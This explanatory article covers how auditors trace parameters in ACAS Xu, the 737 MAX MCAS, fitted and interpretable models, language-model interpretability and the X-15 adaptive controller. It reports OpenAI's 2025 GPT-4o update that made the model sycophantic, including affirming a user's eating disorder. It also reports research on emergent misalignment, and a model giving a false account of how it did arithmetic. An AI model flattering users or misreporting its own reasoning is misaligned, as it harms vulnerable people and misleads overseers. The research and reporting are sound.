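| Per 10,000 encounters | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
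|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions | 1.47 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Alerts | 6,705 | 5,668 | 6,513 |
| Reversals | 270 | 475 | 314 |
| Alerts interrupted by "clear of conflict" | 969 | 701 | 801 |

The first 45 networks led to a quarter more near collisions than the table. One reason was a penalty in the table that stops the system from ending an alert too early. The penalty goes from zero to its full value at a boundary, and the networks smoothed out this jump. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back afterwards with a formula.

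The other reason was that the special loss had widened the gap between the best advisory's score and the rest. ACAS Xu makes hand-set adjustments to the scores in flight, and with the wider gap these often no longer changed the choice. Retraining the networks to reproduce the adjusted choices largely solved the problem.

In simulation, the final networks had 1,451 near collisions, compared with 1,472 for the table. Chance could explain that difference, so the simulations support the claim that compression did not reduce average safety, but they are weak evidence that it improved safety. Reversals were still 16% more frequent with the networks than with the table.

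### What Reluplex proved about the networks

Reluplex, an early verifier for neural networks, can rule out rare errors that simulations might miss. It works on networks with the same activation function as the two-neuron tank network. Each neuron in such a network is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving zero. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can solve. But the 300 neurons in each ACAS Xu network allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

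Reluplex avoids trying every combination of "on" and "off" neurons. It looks for an input that violates the desired property, starting from values that satisfy the linear equations even if some neurons have impossible outputs. It then fixes these errors one by one, and checks a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately only if the fixes keep failing. If it rules out every case, the property holds.

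For example, suppose Reluplex searches the tank network for an error between −1 and 0 (a level that is too high or exactly right) at which the command to add water is at least 0.5. The neuron for low levels would have to output at least 0.5, so the error would also have to be at least 0.5. But the error is at most 0, so no such input exists.

Reluplex was used to test ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. It proved for all 42 networks on which the property was tested that the system orders a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It also proved for 41 networks that "clear of conflict" keeps a good enough score when the intruder is distant and much slower, but it ran out of time on the other four.

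The networks were also supposed never to rate "clear of conflict" as the worst choice under similar conditions. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the developers accepted these because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Six further properties applied to one network each. Reluplex proved four of them, disproved one and ran out of time on one.

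Each of these results concerns a single decision, and a sequence of individually reasonable turns can still lead to a collision.

### Tracing collisions backwards

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters in a closed loop with the aircraft's motion. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that followed every instruction exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

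The analysis rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks. This left a finite number of possible inputs, so a program could run the networks on each one. The program then started from all near collisions and worked out which states one second earlier could have led to them, given the networks' advice. It repeated this step until no earlier states remained or until it reached a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's operating range. In the second case, the rounded system could guide a drone from a safe distance into a near collision.

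Since the rounding might have caused the failure, Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks also failed. With tighter limits on the drone's speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

The 2018 simulations estimated how often near collisions happen, whereas Bak and Tran looked for any encounter that ends in one, so these failures don't contradict the simulations. The table also had near collisions in simulation, at almost the same rate, and might have failed in the same encounters. The failures therefore don't show that the neural networks introduced the danger.

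### How closely the networks match the table

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) give a much less favourable estimate of the networks' accuracy in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. They compared five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, with ACAS Xu tables. Where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", the networks matched it in 92 to 99% of states. Where the table's advisory is a turn, they matched it in only 57 to 70%.

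The lower figures may not measure how well the full set of 45 networks works. Each network handles one value of the time until loss of vertical separation, while each table in the 2026 study covers ten values. Boniol and colleagues took their test states from the tables and do not say whether they tested each network only on states with the value it was trained for. If they used all ten values, about 90% of the states were ones the tested network was not trained to handle.

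The table versions also seem to differ. The 2018 table had 120 million states in total, or 24 million for each previous advisory, and used nine time values. The 2026 tables have about 90 million states for each previous advisory. If so, the networks would have been tested against a different table from the one they were trained to copy, even with the right time value. A weak left turn in place of a strong one also counts as a disagreement, just like a right turn in place of a left.

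The earlier figure of 90 to 94% isn't directly comparable either, because it describes the single large network, not the 45 small ones. But both studies suggest that errors are concentrated where the drone has to manoeuvre. The large network chose the wrong advisory in only 2% of all states, but in 6 to 10% of those where the table's advisory was a turn. An average over all states hides this, because "clear of conflict" is correct in most of them.

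### An exact way to shrink the table

Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the tables without fitting anything. A binary decision diagram represents a table as a series of yes-or-no questions and stores identical parts only once. Suppose a table has entries for 16 distances, numbered from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary, and only the first eight entries are instructions to turn. The first digit is 0 for those eight and 1 for the rest, so one question about that digit can replace all 16 entries.

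The method works well for ACAS Xu because large groups of neighbouring states have the same advice. The researchers wrote each state as 30 binary digits, using a code in which neighbouring values differ by only one digit. For one of the five tables, putting the questions in a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638. The final programs are 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each table, and the researchers checked them against every table entry. On a desktop computer, an answer took 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 1.58 for a neural network.

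A diagram with half a million questions is too large for a person to understand by reading, but a computer can answer precise queries about all of it. To check a property, the computer combines the diagram with the property's conditions and searches for a state that violates the property. Boniol and colleagues used this method to prove that the system gives "clear of conflict" for a range of states in which a slower intruder is behind the drone. This condition compares two speeds, which makes it awkward for verifiers that need a separate range for each input.

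They also checked the ten Reluplex properties and found that four fail in some of the tables. They conclude that several properties proved for the networks don't hold for the tables that the networks copy, but the Reluplex results support this only weakly. Reluplex ran out of time on one of the four properties and had already found counterexamples to another in 35 networks. It proved a third for only one network, and the tables violate that property for just two of the five previous advisories. The fourth concerns the score of "clear of conflict", but the diagrams store no scores, so the property can't be tested on them in its original form. A violation may also mean that the property is wrong and the table is right, since people wrote the properties by hand.

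Although they reproduce the table's best-scoring advisory exactly at every grid point, the missing scores also limit how a drone could use the diagrams. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one before choosing an advisory, so the version by Boniol and colleagues handles only one intruder, as they acknowledge. Julian and colleagues also describe using the scores to average over uncertain sensor readings and to make adjustments in flight, which the diagrams can't support.

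Published accounts leave it unclear how widely each design is used. TCAS was mandatory on large airliners worldwide when Holland and colleagues wrote in 2013. Jeannin and colleagues expected the airliner version of ACAS X to enter service around 2020. ACAS Xu flew on a NASA drone in a 2014 test, and Boniol and colleagues call its tables certified and operational in 2026 without naming an approval or an aircraft that uses them. None of these papers reports any use of the neural version in service. Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that neural networks had no precedent in safety-critical certified avionics, and Bak and Tran still described the networks as an early prototype in 2022.

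## Can an auditor find out why a parameter has its value?

An auditor who finds K = 1 in the tank's controller can't tell from the number who set it or why, when it last changed, or which tests relied on the earlier value. It would help if the engineer left a short note saying that K was set to 1 because the valve's strength b was about 1 in March, and that the controller was tested with the tank starting 10 cm low. If a crew later fits a valve two and a half times as strong, an auditor with the note can see that the reason for K = 1 no longer holds and that someone must repeat the test.

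### Traceability in aircraft software

Such notes are compulsory in aviation. Authorities normally judge airliner software by DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. It has five levels of rigour, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety.

DO-178C relies heavily on traceability. Developers derive software requirements from the requirements for the whole system, refine them until a programmer can work from them, and then write the code. They record the links between these stages and link each requirement to its tests and the results. An auditor can trace a piece of code back to the reason for it, or trace a requirement forward to the test that checked it.

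Suppose the tank must recover from a 10 cm disturbance to within 1 cm of the mark in five steps, for any valve strength b between 0.5 and 1.5. Each step multiplies the error by (1 − bK), so the gain K has to lie between about 0.74 and 1.09. The choice of K = 1 now has a documented reason, and the auditor can see which other values would have worked. If the plant orders a valve of strength 2, the auditor can follow the links from the assumption about b to the gain and to every test that used it.

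Some values don't come from a higher-level requirement. An engineer might limit the valve to 80% of its range because the pipe rattles beyond that. DO-178C calls such a limit a derived requirement, and developers have to justify it and pass it to the people who assess the system's safety. Recording the justification guards against what happened with TCAS, where engineers no longer knew why some rules existed.

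The method suits hand-set values because a person who chooses a value usually has a reason and can write it down. The reason may still be wrong, and some people who relied on the old value may not hear about the new one.

### The stabiliser limit on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a sensor wrongly reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. In response, a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

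MCAS looked easy to audit because people had written its rules and it had a few named limits, including how far it could move the stabiliser in one activation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces the history of that limit. It was originally 0.6°. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing raised it to 2.5° and let MCAS operate at lower speeds, because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall. The technical reason for the higher limit is that a control surface has less effect at low speed and has to move further.

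The new limit made another assumption more important, about how quickly pilots would react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the design assumed a pilot would respond to an unwanted activation within 4 seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, or a little over 1° in that time, which a pilot should have been able to correct. Under the old limit, an activation ended by itself after about 2.2 seconds, before the pilot was expected to act. Under the new limit it could last more than 9 seconds, so how far the stabiliser moved now depended on how quickly the pilot reacted.

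The 4 seconds came from US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, which tells test pilots to allow 1 second for noticing a fault and 3 for reacting. The panel found no studies to support these figures. It traced the 3 seconds back decades, citing guidance from 1968, when crews monitored the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event.

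Boeing also had its own contrary evidence from 2012, before it raised the limit. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee reports that Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, because no specific rule required it to.

The limit was also easy to misread, because 2.5° applied to each activation, not to the total. If a pilot used the electric trim switch to move the stabiliser back, MCAS could activate again 5 seconds later. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2° in the nose-down direction, so two full activations without correction were enough to reach the end of its range, compared with seven under the old limit. On the Lion Air flight, the first to crash, MCAS activated more than 20 times. An earlier version on a military tanker could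 move the stabiliser only once per activation and used at least two sensors, while the 737 MAX version relied on one sensor at a time.

Other numbers in the safety case had a source but did not fit their use. Regulations require an airliner to remain controllable after 3 seconds of unwanted trim movement. Boeing tested this with a movement of 0.6°, which is 3 seconds at the main electric trim's rate of 0.2° per second. At MCAS's faster rate, the movement would have been 0.81°. MCAS's original limit was also 0.6°, but the two values are unrelated, and anyone searching the files for the old limit would have found both.

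The safety assessment also included a factor of one in a thousand for the chance that the aircraft would be in a less usual part of its flight range. A hazardous failure may have a probability of at most one in ten million, so this factor allowed the system itself to fail with a probability of one in ten thousand. The panel believed that the factor came from guidance on selecting flight tests and was not meant for this calculation. An auditor who only checked that the number matched its source would have missed the problem.

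### Who knew about the new limit

Boeing's programme managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not determine whether the technical pilot did.

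Courthouse News reported in 2020 that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the redesign, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not.

| Person or document | State of knowledge about the redesign |
|---|---|
| Boeing's programme managers | Approved it on 30 March 2016 |
| Boeing's internal MCAS requirements | Gave the new limit of 2.5° from the same day |
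| FAA flight-test staff | Knew about it |
| FAA certification engineers | Said they were unaware of it |
| FAA staff responsible for pilot training | Said they were unaware of it |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Boeing did not update them to describe the low-speed extension |
| Pilots' operating manual | Did not describe MCAS |

Commercial pressure contributed to these gaps. In 2013, a group of Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system because, according to their notes, presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". The programme aimed to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the new one without simulator training.

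Boeing told the committee that it had informed regulators of the changed design many times and that FAA staff had watched it operate in test flights. The international panel agreed that the FAA was not completely unaware of MCAS, but found that the information was fragmented and had gone to disconnected groups.

In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about the speeds at which MCAS could operate (Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

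Some people inside Boeing asked the questions an auditor would ask. In December 2015, an engineer authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016, a colleague answered a similar question by saying that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty, but it did not shut down in either crash.

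Pilots first learned of MCAS from Boeing after the Lion Air crash. A Boeing bulletin and an FAA directive told crews how to respond to the nose-down movement, but neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described it to airlines on 10 November 2018, twelve days after the crash.

The certification process did not catch any of this. In a later audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that its limitations had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The audit found that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one, The Columbian reported. A draft FAA review after the first crash also found no "noncompliances", but it concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment.

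After the crashes, House investigators were able to use written records, an estimated 600,000 pages, to identify who approved the redesign and on which morning. But before certification, nobody responsible for the audit had connected the new limit to the assumptions and training decisions that depended on the old design.

### Why a weight has no comparable record

A developer could keep a complete history of every weight in a neural network. Saving all 275,717 parameters from the quadrotor study after each of its 750 updates would produce about 207 million numbers, which take up less than a gigabyte. An auditor could then see when any weight changed and by how much. But the reason for each change would be the same: the training program estimated that this small adjustment would improve the score, given the values of all the other weights at that moment.

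The auditor can trace the tank's fitted gain to individual log entries. If the operator's last command had been 2.0 instead of 3.0, the gain would have been 10.9/14, or 0.78, instead of 0.99. To measure the effect of one training example on a large network, an auditor might have to retrain the network without that example. Even then, differences caused by the random numbers used in training could hide the effect.

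Requirements and tests also no longer correspond to individual parts of the program. The code that runs a network is short, because it repeats the same multiplications and additions for every neuron. DO-178C requires developers of critical software to check that their tests exercise all of the code, which helps find untested behaviour in ordinary programs. For the two-neuron tank network, a single test with the level 2 cm too low runs every line. It also covers both outcomes of the activation function, since one neuron is on and the other is off. But neither that test nor the operator's log shows how the network responds to an overfull tank.

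A network with frozen weights can give the same output every time it receives the same input, so EUROCAE's description of AI systems in aviation as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" is misleading for such networks. The tank network is deterministic, but its tests can still miss half of its behaviour.

An audit of a fitted system therefore has to focus on the training data, the objective, the training program and the test results. Conventional traceability still works for some of these. For example, a person chose the coefficient of 4 for heading error in the quadrotor's reward and could record why. An auditor can also ask who collected the data, which cases they left out, and whether anyone used the test data during training.

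### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version of this approach learning assurance, and describes it in a concept paper on machine learning whose second issue appeared in 2024. Learning assurance aims to give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will work on data it hasn't seen.

Developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. From this they derive requirements for the data, such as which conditions it must cover and how accurate it must be. They keep separate data for training, choosing between models and the final test, and document how they trained the model. They then check the model's performance and stability, convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft, and check it again because conversion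 can change the results.

The tank's operational design domain would include levels above and below the mark. The operator's log contains only low levels, so a reviewer could reject the log before anyone trained a network. Traceability links run from a requirement to the data, and from the data to the behaviour of the whole model. DO-178C can still cover the ordinary code around the model.

This process depends on people listing the right conditions. For example, a data requirement based on the assumptions behind the racing car's verified networks would not have included data from hallways with shiny surfaces. The MCAS safety assessment had the same weakness, because it relied on an assumption about pilots that did not hold in the accidents.

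The industry has not yet settled on a standard for this kind of evidence. SAE International, which writes engineering standards, set up a joint committee with EUROCAE in 2019. The committee first examined the gaps in existing standards, which SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes as necessary to understand why developers cannot reliably use those standards for AI.

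The committee's planned standard is numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the new target. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that June, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE is targeting June 2027 for a companion report on reinforcement learning, the method that produced the quadrotor and observatory policies.

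*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year study, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

### Where EU law draws the line

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's makers have duties only if the system counts as AI. Article 3(1) defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, which helps to interpret the definition, excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined to carry out operations automatically. The tank controller with K = 1 is therefore outside the definition, and MCAS very probably is too.

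Some hand-written systems still count as AI under the same recital, because it includes methods that infer from encoded human knowledge. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example.

Simple fitted models are harder to classify. The Commission's guidelines exclude some systems that can infer but do little more than basic data processing, and mention linear and logistic regression in this context. They also exclude simple predictions, such as forecasting with a historical average. The tank's fitted gain would probably be excluded too. If a developer trained the two-neuron network to give the same commands, the network's status would be less clear, even though an observer could not tell the two controllers apart.

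The guidelines also leave some doubt about whether the definition covers a regression that helps decide who gets a loan, because they discuss regression mainly as an established optimisation method. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The definition depends on where a system's rules came from and how sophisticated the system is, but not on how much harm it could do. The Act deals with harm separately, and its detailed documentation duties apply mainly to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Aircraft remain largely under aviation law.

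### Fitted models small enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should avoid opaque models in high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she objects to the common practice of training a complex model and then fitting a simpler one to explain it. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

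Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. For data with meaningful variables, such as age or medical history, many different models often perform almost equally well. She argues that such a large group is likely to include a simple model.

One such model, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure while doctors monitor the brain's electrical activity. Struck and colleagues published it in 2017, using a method that Rudin helped to develop. It gives points for six findings:

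| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity | 2 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| Occasional epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Additional sharp, fast or rhythmic features in a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |

If s is the total, the estimated risk is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − s))

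A patient with an earlier seizure and a pattern on one side of the brain repeating more than twice per second has 3 points and a risk of 50%. If the patient's file lists the earlier seizure by mistake, a doctor can check at the bedside that the total falls to 2 and the risk to 27%.

The points came from an optimiser, which searched for small whole numbers that predicted seizures well in past patients, with a penalty for each additional finding. An auditor who asks why brief bursts earn 2 points has to go back to the data and the objective, as with the tank's fitted gain of 0.99. But the auditor can see what the 2 does and ask a neurologist whether it makes sense. Five of the six findings have the same weight, which is close to the equal weighting that Dawes favoured.

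The main objection is that some tasks seem to need much larger models. Nobody has found a points table that can translate a novel or write a computer program, and Rudin's argument about accuracy is strongest for data whose columns already have meaning. In the quadrotor study, a controller with eight named gains nearly matched the neural policy at following a path but caught far fewer thrown balls when time was short. A different readable design might do better.

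### What researchers can read inside a large model

When a model is too large to read directly, researchers try to reconstruct how it reached a particular output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute, made of units called features, for part of the model. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a place. The researchers then traced which features influenced one another as the model answered a single prompt.

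When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features related to Texas became active before it answered "Austin". To test whether these features affected the answer, the researchers replaced them with features related to California inside the original model, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible description of the weights, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change and then observed it.

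The same study shows why an auditor should not simply ask the model for its reasons. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to compute its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, it instead described the method taught in schools of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each tracing covers one prompt and describes the substitute model, which may work differently from the original. The researchers can use a tracing to explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but not to identify the training text that produced those features or to predict what the model will do with an untraced prompt.

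## What happens when a parameter is changed, or keeps changing in use?

An engineer who edits one entry in a gain schedule knows without testing where the controller's behaviour will change. The tank's schedule had a gain of 2 for low supply pressure and 0.5 for high pressure. If the engineer lowers the first gain to 1.5, the controller removes three-quarters of the error per step at low pressure instead of all of it. Its behaviour at high pressure stays the same.

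Changing one hand-set value leaves the others alone, whereas refitting a model to new data can change all of its parameters at once. An edit to a named setting can still cause trouble elsewhere, as with the night operator's gain change that set off alarms on the day shift, or the small TCAS revision that took nearly six years.

### A refitted line

An example with two parameters is enough to show the effect. Suppose a program fits a straight line to two measurements, y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1, and gets y = x. Then a third measurement arrives, y = 4 at x = 2, and the program refits the line by least squares.

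The average x is now 1 and the average y is 5/3. To get the slope, the program multiplies each point's distance from the average x by its distance from the average y, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared x distances:

slope = [(−1)(−5/3) + (0)(−2/3) + (1)(7/3)] / (1 + 0 + 1) = 2

A least-squares line passes through the average point, so the new line is

y = 2x − 1/3

The prediction at x = 0 has moved from 0 to −1/3, although the measurement there is still 0 and was part of the new fit. At x = 1 the prediction has gone from 1 to 5/3. The slope and the intercept affect the prediction at almost every x, so the program can't raise the line at x = 2 without moving it elsewhere.

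A large network is more flexible than a line and can often fit new examples without getting the old ones wrong, but its predictions elsewhere may still change. For example, the curve y = x² passes through all three points and matches the original line at 0 and 1, but at x = 0.5 it predicts 0.25 instead of 0.5.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had changed and why its checks missed the problem.

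OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it the previous May. For each update, OpenAI trains the model on example answers and then uses reinforcement learning, with several reward signals used to score its replies. People choose the signals and their relative weights, much as the quadrotor researchers chose the coefficients of their reward.

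The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

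For example, suppose an honest reply scores 3 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and each of two changes shifts the balance by 2 points towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the honest reply 1 point ahead, but both together put the flattering reply 1 point ahead, and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Its post gives no results from retraining the model with one of the changes left out, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. In an earlier post, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) quoted that passage and called the earlier post "relatively thin".

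Before the release, OpenAI had these signs of how the model behaved:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by the company's experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its expert testers did not explicitly flag it. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The testers' impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update, and OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

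The user trial was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. A model that training had pushed towards pleasing people would tend to do well in such a trial, whether or not its answers were good for them.

The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. According to OpenAI, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT responded with affirmations celebrating hunger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

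By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives with a user's messages. The change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The GPT-4o update was meant to affect how the model talked to everyone. Training a model further on one narrow task can have a more surprising side effect. Its answers to questions outside that task may start to conflict with the values or intentions its developers wanted it to follow, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

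Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for its causes. The damage is broad but uneven, so the same narrow training can spoil a model's answers to some test questions much more than to others. Before the narrow training, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes a prompt. They could partly predict from the activations for a test question how well aligned the model's answer would be after the training.

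They also compared activations before and after the narrow training. On the test questions, the activations had shifted in directions moderately to highly similar to those on the training prompts. One would expect this if the same weights help produce both kinds of answer, just as the same slope and intercept determine every point on the line. The similarity doesn't prove that the shared shift causes the bad answers. To test that, researchers would have to reverse the shift and see whether the answers improved.

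### Ways to limit side effects

The simplest protection is to keep old versions. OpenAI could withdraw its update because it still had the earlier model, and developers who build on a language model can avoid surprises if the supplier lets them stay on a fixed version. But going back to old weights also gives up whatever the update improved. An engineer who regrets one edit to a gain schedule can undo it and keep the others, but OpenAI couldn't simply remove the thumbs-up signal's contribution from the finished weights, because training had combined it with everything else.

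Developers can also run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after every change to see whether anything has become worse. A test at x = 0 would catch the refitted line's error of −1/3. If the program had fitted y = x² instead, that test would miss the change at x = 0.5. Similarly, OpenAI had no tests that directly measured sycophancy until it added them after the rollback. The company also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

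A third approach is to restrict what the new training can change. In the line example, the program could hold the intercept at 0 and refit only the slope, which becomes (0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 4) / (0 + 1 + 4) = 1.8. The prediction at x = 0 stays correct, but the prediction at x = 1 is now 1.8, even further from the measured value of 1 than when both parameters were refitted.

It works better to add something that is active only where the new behaviour belongs:

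y = x + 2 × max(0, x − 1)

The added term is a single neuron with the same activation function as in the tank network. It outputs zero up to x = 1, so predictions there don't change, and it raises the prediction at x = 2 to the required 4. This was easy because x = 1 is an obvious boundary. For a language model, a developer would need to know which of all possible prompts the new training should affect.

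Changing the training procedure may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules for one narrow task, looking for a version of the model that learned the task equally well with less damage to its other answers. They found no strong example, but one may still exist for that task or for others they didn't test.

### Gains that adjust themselves

In the cases so far, people decide when a parameter changes, but in adaptive control the controller keeps adjusting its own parameters while it runs. The best-known cautionary case is the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, and the other two had gains that the pilot could select.

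The X-15 was a good test for adaptive control because its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a strong effect lower down. A high gain made the aircraft follow the pilot's commands closely, but the highest safe gain changed throughout the flight. A gain schedule would have needed accurate measurements of the surrounding air and good knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The MH-96 controller instead raised its gain until the control loop was about to oscillate, and lowered it when oscillation appeared. This method was a continuous, automatic version of the test Ziegler and Nichols used to find the ultimate gain.

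Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule. A filter picks out the part of the controller's command at the frequency where instability would show, and the gain computer calculates

y = size of that oscillation − threshold

The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative, so engineers don't choose a fixed value for it. They set the threshold, the filter, the limits on the gain and how fast it can change.

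The tank shows the weakness of such a rule. Suppose the supply pressure is very low, so that the valve's strength b is only 0.25, and the controller may raise K to at most 6. At that gain, each step multiplies the error by −0.5, so the loop settles, and K stays at 6 as long as the tank stays quiet. When the pressure recovers, b rises to 1, and the loop now settles only if K is below 2. Suppose the level is 0.1 cm too low at that point, and the controller lowers K by 1 after every step that leaves an error of more than 0.2 cm in either direction. The next errors, in centimetres, are −0.5, 2, −6, 12, −12 and 0. K reaches its ideal value of 1, but only after the error has grown from 0.1 cm to 12 cm.

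### What the adaptive gains did on the X-15

Over 65 flights, the MH-96 mostly worked well. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the aircraft's response to the pilot's commands was nearly constant in almost all aerodynamic flight conditions. In the report, a pilot rated the aircraft with the MH-96 far above the two with conventional gains in ballistic flight and on re-entry. It damped oscillations earlier in the descent, before the forces on the aircraft began to build up.

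But the gain was away from its ideal value most of the time. Electrical noise, turbulence or a pilot's sharp command could look like the start of an oscillation, and the controller would lower the gain just when the pilot needed it. Too high a gain was more dangerous. On re-entry, the tail surfaces became effective again and the gain should have fallen, but mechanical play in the control system hid small oscillations, so the gain stayed at its maximum until a larger disturbance took up the slack.

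A second limit was that the tail surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. If an oscillation required faster movement, the surfaces lagged behind the commands, and the lag sustained the oscillation. Large signals could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation that the gain computer was meant to detect, causing it to raise the gain further. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, an oscillation in pitch could use up the movement needed for roll. On two flights, this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

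On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft to about 266,000 ft. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 leaves its carrier aircraft |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of an experiment in the wingtip starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:40 to 10:32:00 | During a planned manoeuvre, the aircraft banks too far and starts drifting to the right |
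| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to drive the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

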